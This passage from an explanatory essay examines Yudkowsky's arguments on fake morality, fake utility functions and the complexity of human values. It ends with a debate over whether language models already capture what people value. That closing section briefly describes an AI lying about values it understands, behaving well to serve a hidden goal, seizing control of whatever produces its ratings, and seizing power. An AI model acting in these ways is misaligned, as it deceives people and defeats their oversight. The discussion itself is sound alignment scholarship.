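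This pattern might also have nothing to do with the effects of leaving religion. Researchers can't randomly assign people to lose their faith, and those who leave may have been unusual beforehand. Someone who never cared much about authority or purity would probably find it easier to leave a strict church, and would then score between believers and people who were never religious without having changed. Following the same people from before they leave until long afterwards only partly solves this problem, known as self-selection, because a divorce or a move to a new city might change both a person's faith and their values.

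Surveys about volunteering or values are also hard to interpret because they rely on people's own answers, and believers may have more reason to exaggerate. *The Influence of Divine Rewards and Punishments on Religious Prosociality* (Saleam and Moustafa, 2016), a review of earlier research, cites evidence that reminders of God lead religious people to describe themselves in unrealistically flattering ways.

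Former believers may still have some fear of divine punishment. Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) investigated negative religious beliefs that linger after people leave religion in *To Hell With the Devil*. If an ex-believer still half expects hell, their good behaviour is poor evidence that people can be moral without fearing it.

Economic games avoid the problem of self-report because players decide what to do with real money. For *Religious Pro-Sociality?* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Neuman, 2014), interviewers visited homes in Granada, Spain, where 766 adults played three games. In the simplest, each player divided €20 between themselves and an anonymous stranger. Players sealed their decisions in envelopes so that neither the interviewers nor the stranger would know who had given what. One player in ten received real money for one of their decisions.

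After the researchers adjusted for factors like age and income, people with no religion gave about 90 cents less than the others, though this difference was only marginally significant. They also offered about 55 cents less in a game where the stranger could reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. In the third game, which tested whether players would trust a stranger with €10 and whether the stranger would return the favour, religion made no clear difference.

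Of the 240 non-religious players, 94 had grown up Catholic. If a Catholic upbringing had left them more generous, they should have given more than the rest, but the two groups did not differ reliably in any of the games. This counts against religious residue, at least for generosity towards strangers. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who never said that former believers would be as generous as current ones. The researchers could also have missed a small difference, because they had only 94 former Catholics to compare.

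Generosity in the games may have been linked to churchgoing rather than belief in God. Catholics who went to church less than once a month showed no statistically significant difference in giving from non-religious people, while those who went more often gave about €1.50 more. The researchers suspect that churchgoing encourages generosity, but generous people may also be more inclined to go to church. If churchgoing does encourage generosity, a person who stops attending could become less generous while still objecting to murder as strongly as before.

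### Does belief in a punishing God keep people honest?

The fundamentalists assume that God's threats restrain people. Saleam and Moustafa describe two studies in which people took a maths quiz on which they could cheat anonymously. Those who thought of God as punishing and vengeful cheated less than those who thought of God as forgiving and kind. This was true whether they described God before or after the quiz, so they weren't just adjusting their picture of God to excuse what they had done. But strict people might be drawn to a strict God, in which case their honesty would not come from fear.

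Researchers try to rule this out with "priming" experiments, which expose randomly chosen people to religious words or texts before they make a decision. In a mostly Muslim sample, people who read passages of the Qur'an about divine punishment reported stronger intentions to help than people who read about God's mercy. In Burkina Faso, people reminded of supernatural punishment cooperated more in a game involving trust.

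Saleam and Moustafa conclude that fear of punishment and hope of reward partly motivate religious people to behave well. But the priming research they reviewed in 2016 was already in dispute. Some experiments had found no effect, and reminders of secular institutions sometimes worked as well as reminders of God. One team pooled the results and used two statistical methods to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. Religion had a robust effect under only one of the methods.

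If the effect is real, it casts some doubt on Yudkowsky's advice that believers can "simply not do" whatever they fear God may leave unpunished, though it doesn't threaten his main conclusion. Believers who expect God to forgive them are already close to the situation he describes, because they still have God's rules but face little threat of punishment, and they cheated more on the quiz. But cheating on a quiz is a small temptation with no obvious victim, and people who do it may still be horrified by murder.

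## How does the argument lead to "Fake Utility Functions" and the complexity of human values?

*Fake Morality* ends with advice from two philosophers. The first recommends selfishness, arguing that people who set out to improve society meddle in their neighbours' affairs and make everyone unhappy, whereas the best-paid job is the one that the market expects to produce the most value. The second recommends altruism, arguing that life is like a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The best strategy, on this view, is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move. The second philosopher adds that people don't like jerks and that those who contribute to society are happier.

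Yudkowsky suggests ignoring the philosophers' recommendations and looking only at their reasons. The first philosopher appeals entirely to what is good for everyone, and the second entirely to what is good for the individual. This suggests that the consideration someone uses to justify a principle shows what they value. But Yudkowsky says the real altruist is whichever philosopher "actually holds open doors for little old ladies", who may not be the first.

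### Whose values does an argument reveal?

People often argue from their listener's values instead of their own. A doctor who wants a patient to quit smoking may mention the price of cigarettes without caring about the patient's savings. Several commenters read the two philosophers this way. One thought the second was an altruist who didn't trust others to be altruistic and so gave them selfish reasons. Another thought the first sounded like an egoist trying to convince altruists. A third pointed out that everyone already knows the selfish argument for selfishness, so a speaker who wants to sound clever will look for a different one.

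A better test is to ask what the speaker would do if the reason failed. Suppose good evidence showed that selfish societies are miserable. If the first philosopher cares about everyone's welfare, he should stop recommending selfishness. If he looks for another argument instead, welfare was never his reason. The bathroom threat example works the same way, except that it removes a punishment instead of an argument.

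It also works when people are trying to persuade themselves, since they have no other listener to please. Even when an argument reveals nothing about the speaker, it shows which value is supposed to persuade the listener. A patient who quits smoking only to save money has no reason to refuse free cigarettes.

### One simple goal for a superintelligence

*Fake Utility Functions* applies this test to people who think they have found the one simple goal that would make a superintelligence safe. A superintelligence is a machine far more intelligent than any human, and Yudkowsky expects it to steer the future towards whatever its utility function ranks highest. He takes some of the blame for these proposals because, years earlier, he had used the word "supergoal" for the goal from which an AI's other goals derive, and some readers then looked for the greatest goal of all.

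In his main example, someone proposes that the machine should maximise complexity. When asked what would happen to a mother's love for her children, they reply that the machine will see how complicated the parent-child relationship is and so encourage mothers to love their children.

A machine that really wanted complexity would look for something more complex than the mothers and children. If it could make such a thing out of the same matter, it would have no reason to keep them. Love would be only an instrumental value to it, like the penicillin in Yudkowsky's earlier example.

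The proposer's justification also shows that they really value love, because they defend complexity by saying that it will preserve love. Someone who valued only complexity would instead defend love by saying that it makes the world more complex, and would add that we should stop valuing the relationship if it ever became simpler. Yudkowsky compares this to selling bananas. You will sell more of them by claiming that bananas lead to better sex than by claiming that sex is worth having only when it leads to bananas.

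The proposer could say that they mentioned love only because their listener cares about it, but that wouldn't help the proposal even if it were true. A listener who wants to preserve love should ask for a machine that does that, and a complexity maximiser would be a very unreliable choice.

In *Fake Optimization Criteria*, Yudkowsky argues that people can be so wrong about what their own goal implies because humans evolved a talent for arguing that almost any goal supports almost any action. An Inquisitor could explain why God's infinite love for His children required burning some of them at the stake. But it is hard to prove that someone is rationalising. You might argue that if Robert Mugabe, then the president of Zimbabwe, had cared only for his country's good, he would have resigned. Mugabe could argue the opposite, and nobody has a perfectly impartial reasoner to settle the question.

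Yudkowsky uses natural selection as a substitute for an impartial reasoner because it has no sense of kindness or beauty to distort its results. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards thought that if selection favoured groups with small populations, animals would evolve to restrain their breeding, leaving enough food for everyone. When researchers tried this kind of selection in the laboratory, the animals evolved cannibalism instead. Eating the neighbours' young also keeps the population down, but it doesn't require an animal to have fewer young of its own, as restraint does.

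The experiment can't show why Wynne-Edwards expected restraint. He may have been influenced by what he found appealing, as Yudkowsky believes, or he may have overlooked the alternative. Either way, the criterion was easy to state, but the result was not what its most prominent advocate expected.

### From one fake principle to a thousand desires

Exposing a fake principle doesn't prove that human values are complex. The person who defends complexity for the sake of love might care only about love, in which case the test would have replaced one simple principle with another. Complexity of value is the further thesis that human values have many independent parts and that no short rule can capture them, and it needs its own evidence.

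Yudkowsky's evidence comes mainly from evolution. Natural selection favours only genes that leave more copies of themselves. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he asks why it didn't produce people who care only about spreading their genes. Such people would eat because they knew food helps them reproduce, and they would never have invented condoms.

Yudkowsky's answer is that early brains couldn't reason that far ahead. An animal can't work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and mate in spring. Animals that enjoyed fat did better, and so did animals that enjoyed sex or cared for their young. When our ancestors later became able to plan, they used that ability to get what they already wanted. The single criterion of reproductive success had "splintered into a thousand shards of desire", and people now pursue those desires even when they don't lead to more children. A mother,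 for example, loves her daughter without having deduced from some other value that she should.

This is a good explanation of why people have many drives, but "a thousand" is a figure of speech, not a count. To say how complex human values are, Yudkowsky borrows a measure from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x* is the length of the shortest program *p* that makes a given computer *U* produce it:

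K(x) = the smallest length of p for which U(p) = x.

A million zeros have low complexity, because the short program "print 0 a million times" produces them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

Yudkowsky says we should no more expect to compress human morality into a simple utility function than to compress a large computer file to 10 bits. Ten bits can be set in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so whatever program unpacks them, they can stand for at most 1,024 different files. Likewise, a 10-bit description of someone's values could distinguish only 1,024 possible sets of values.

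This shows that most large files cannot be compressed very far, but it doesn't show that about any particular file. The first million digits of pi look as random as coin tosses, yet a short program can calculate them. Human values might also be simpler than they look. The evolutionary account is a reason to think they are more like coin tosses than the digits of pi, because our desires depend on many accidents of how our ancestors lived.

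A short English sentence can also hide a lot of complexity. The two words "maximise happiness" are enough for a reader who has a human brain and already knows roughly what happiness is, but a programmer would also have to define happiness.

If values are independent, leaving one out could be disastrous. Yudkowsky's example is a superintelligence that wants everything for us that we want for ourselves, except control over our own lives. He compares this to Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people so thoroughly that they leave them nothing to do. A machine that maximises happiness wouldn't protect freedom, even if freedom makes people happy. According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, such a machine would get more happiness from a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

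Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test several moral theories by imagining an all-powerful "Golem Genie" that takes the principles you give it completely literally and enforces them. It might minimise suffering by painlessly killing everyone, or satisfy human desires by rewiring people so that all they want is to lie quietly on the ground. They suggest that we value things besides pleasure, because we dislike the idea of a world of maximum pleasure. Their examples are a good reason not to give these theories to a genie, but they don't prove that no simple theory could succeed.

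### Could the right theory still be simple?

Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, objected in the comments on *Fake Utility Functions* that Yudkowsky hadn't refuted hedonism, the view that happiness is the only thing good in itself. Few utilitarians think people *aim* only at happiness. They think happiness is what makes a person's life go better, whatever the person aims at. Ord imagined someone with a brain malfunction who sincerely tries to have less happiness, less knowledge and fewer friends. These losses are still bad for that person, even though the person values them.

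Yudkowsky replied that he would refuse to have his brain rewired to enjoy an illusion of scientific discovery, and that he regarded this as an important moral decision. He asked why he shouldn't simply say "No" if someone told him that only happiness was good for him. Ord answered that this was an intuition, not an argument, and that his own intuition was the opposite. But Ord wasn't certain of hedonism and had strong reservations about making happiness an AI's goal.

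Ord seems right that the essay doesn't refute hedonism. Yudkowsky calls the complexity of human morality a descriptive fact about people, and people could have many desires even if only one thing were good. A consistent hedonist also passes the test for fake principles by saying that a mother's love is good only when it leads to happiness.

Some people do accept the consequences. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Fake Utility Functions*, a 2011 repost, claimed to value happiness alone and agreed that maximising it would be "the end of all life as we know it", but thought it good enough that whatever remained would be very happy. Yudkowsky consoles himself that people who go this far won't convince anyone else, but an unpopular principle can still be correct. The commenter did concede one complication, that nobody knows how to calculate how happy a given system is. A programmer would also have to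 decide whether two identical happy minds count twice, and whether to maximise total or average happiness.

Other readers would revise their judgments to fit a simpler theory. One recommended compressing your morality into as few explicit values as possible, then looking for places where the result disagrees with your judgments. This reader often found that the judgments needed to change. Another compared ethics to physics, where scientists draw a simple curve through scattered measurements and attribute the scatter to error.

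People do sometimes improve their morality like this, for example by noticing that a prejudice conflicts with a general principle they accept. But physicists can make new measurements to check whether the simple curve was right. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants, a judgment that doesn't fit a simple theory may be an error about those facts. If morality depends on what people would want after careful thought, a theory that ignores a mother's love misdescribes her values unless she would give up that love on reflection.

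Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on LessWrong, has questioned whether he or anyone else would keep all these values after enough thought. People get bored, for instance, but he saw no clear reason to turn boredom into something he wanted to preserve. One reply was that few possible sets of values are simple, so we would need a special reason to expect ours to be. Wei Dai answered that at least some of the brain's complexity is surely irrelevant to what people value, such as whatever gives some people with Tourette's syndrome the urge to swear. He thought anyone who believes that values are complex still needs an argument that a substantial part of the brain's complexity is relevant to them.

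In 2010, he had made a different point, that complex values can lead to a simple outcome. He imagined an alien with all the usual human values and one much stronger desire, to fill the universe with matter that feels nothing but pleasure. As long as the alien can't do this, it lives much like anyone else. If it had a superintelligence, it would turn almost the whole universe into such matter, even though its values are as complex as ours.

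We may be a little like the alien. A person can have enough friends or enough good meals, and the resources of a galaxy might satisfy most human desires many times over. The few desires that have no limit would then determine what happens to the remaining resources. If so, an AI with only those few values might achieve almost everything we want, and programmers might be able to write those values down by hand.

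That depends on how the values combine. Suppose a future scores 0 for friendship and 1,000 for pleasure. Adding the scores gives 1,000, so the missing friendship hardly matters, but multiplying them gives 0. Wei Dai acknowledged that his suggestion assumes something like addition, and worried people would use it as an excuse for clinging to their One Great Moral Principle.

### Do language models already know what we value?

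Programmers may not need to write human values down if a machine can learn them. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had already made considerable progress toward this. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, even when their words left something out. He thought Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should therefore conclude that making AI safe was easier than they had expected.

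Barnett's claim was about specifying human values, which means producing a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Readers often took him to mean that the institute had predicted AIs would never *understand* those values, but he repeatedly denied meaning this. An AI might understand our values perfectly and still lie to us about them, whereas people could ask GPT-4 and get useful answers. Barnett granted that this didn't make an AI *care* about the answers. He thought the institute had treated specifying values and getting an AI to care about them as two hard problems, and that the first now looked much easier.

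Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to be good at predicting human judgments. He saw the difficulty as getting human values into its preferences, and said their complexity mattered because it made that harder. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use such bearings if anyone could build it, but rough bearings aren't what stops it from working. In May 2024, he added a note to one of his 2007 essays saying it was about the complexity of what an AI would have to want, not what it could understand.

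People can understand a morality without sharing it. An atheist, for example, can learn every rule of a religion and accurately predict what believers will condemn without wanting to obey any of them.

Barnett's best response is that a good model of human values shortens the instructions an AI needs. Human values may have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even their shortest complete description is very long, but their complexity *given* the model may be low, because the instruction can be "do what this model rates highly." Yudkowsky objected that an AI might find a way to control whatever produces the ratings instead of doing what people want. Another commenter pointed out that a better model of the world also makes bad goals easier to specify, so the result depends on whether training makes an AI more likely to end up with the good ones.

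Some of Barnett's defenders asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 was only predicting human preferences and had no preferences of its own. Good behaviour doesn't answer the question, since an AI could behave well either out of care for people or to serve some other goal. A year after his post, Barnett restated his case in terms of behaviour. He said that language models, unlike the machines in older thought experiments, generally didn't follow a badly worded goal to a disastrous extreme.

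Yudkowsky was still pessimistic in September 2025, when he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's prediction that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the book's companion website, argues that a few humanlike drives wouldn't be enough to save us. An AI with its own strange version of curiosity might keep humans around but alter them to suit its tastes, much as people who love nature might still get rid of malaria-carrying mosquitoes.

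Others think that language models have changed the problem without solving it. *alignment is proven tractable* calls them "categorically much better" for getting values into a machine, but warns that deliberate tricks easily make them misbehave and that they sometimes misbehave without any tricks. Models that soon forget each conversation are also the easiest case, because they need to behave well only for a short time. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with alien motives could still refuse to seize power, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this with AIs smarter than humans. In 2026, language models were far more capable than GPT-4, but researchers still disagreed about whether the models' good behaviour was evidence of what a much more powerful AI would want.
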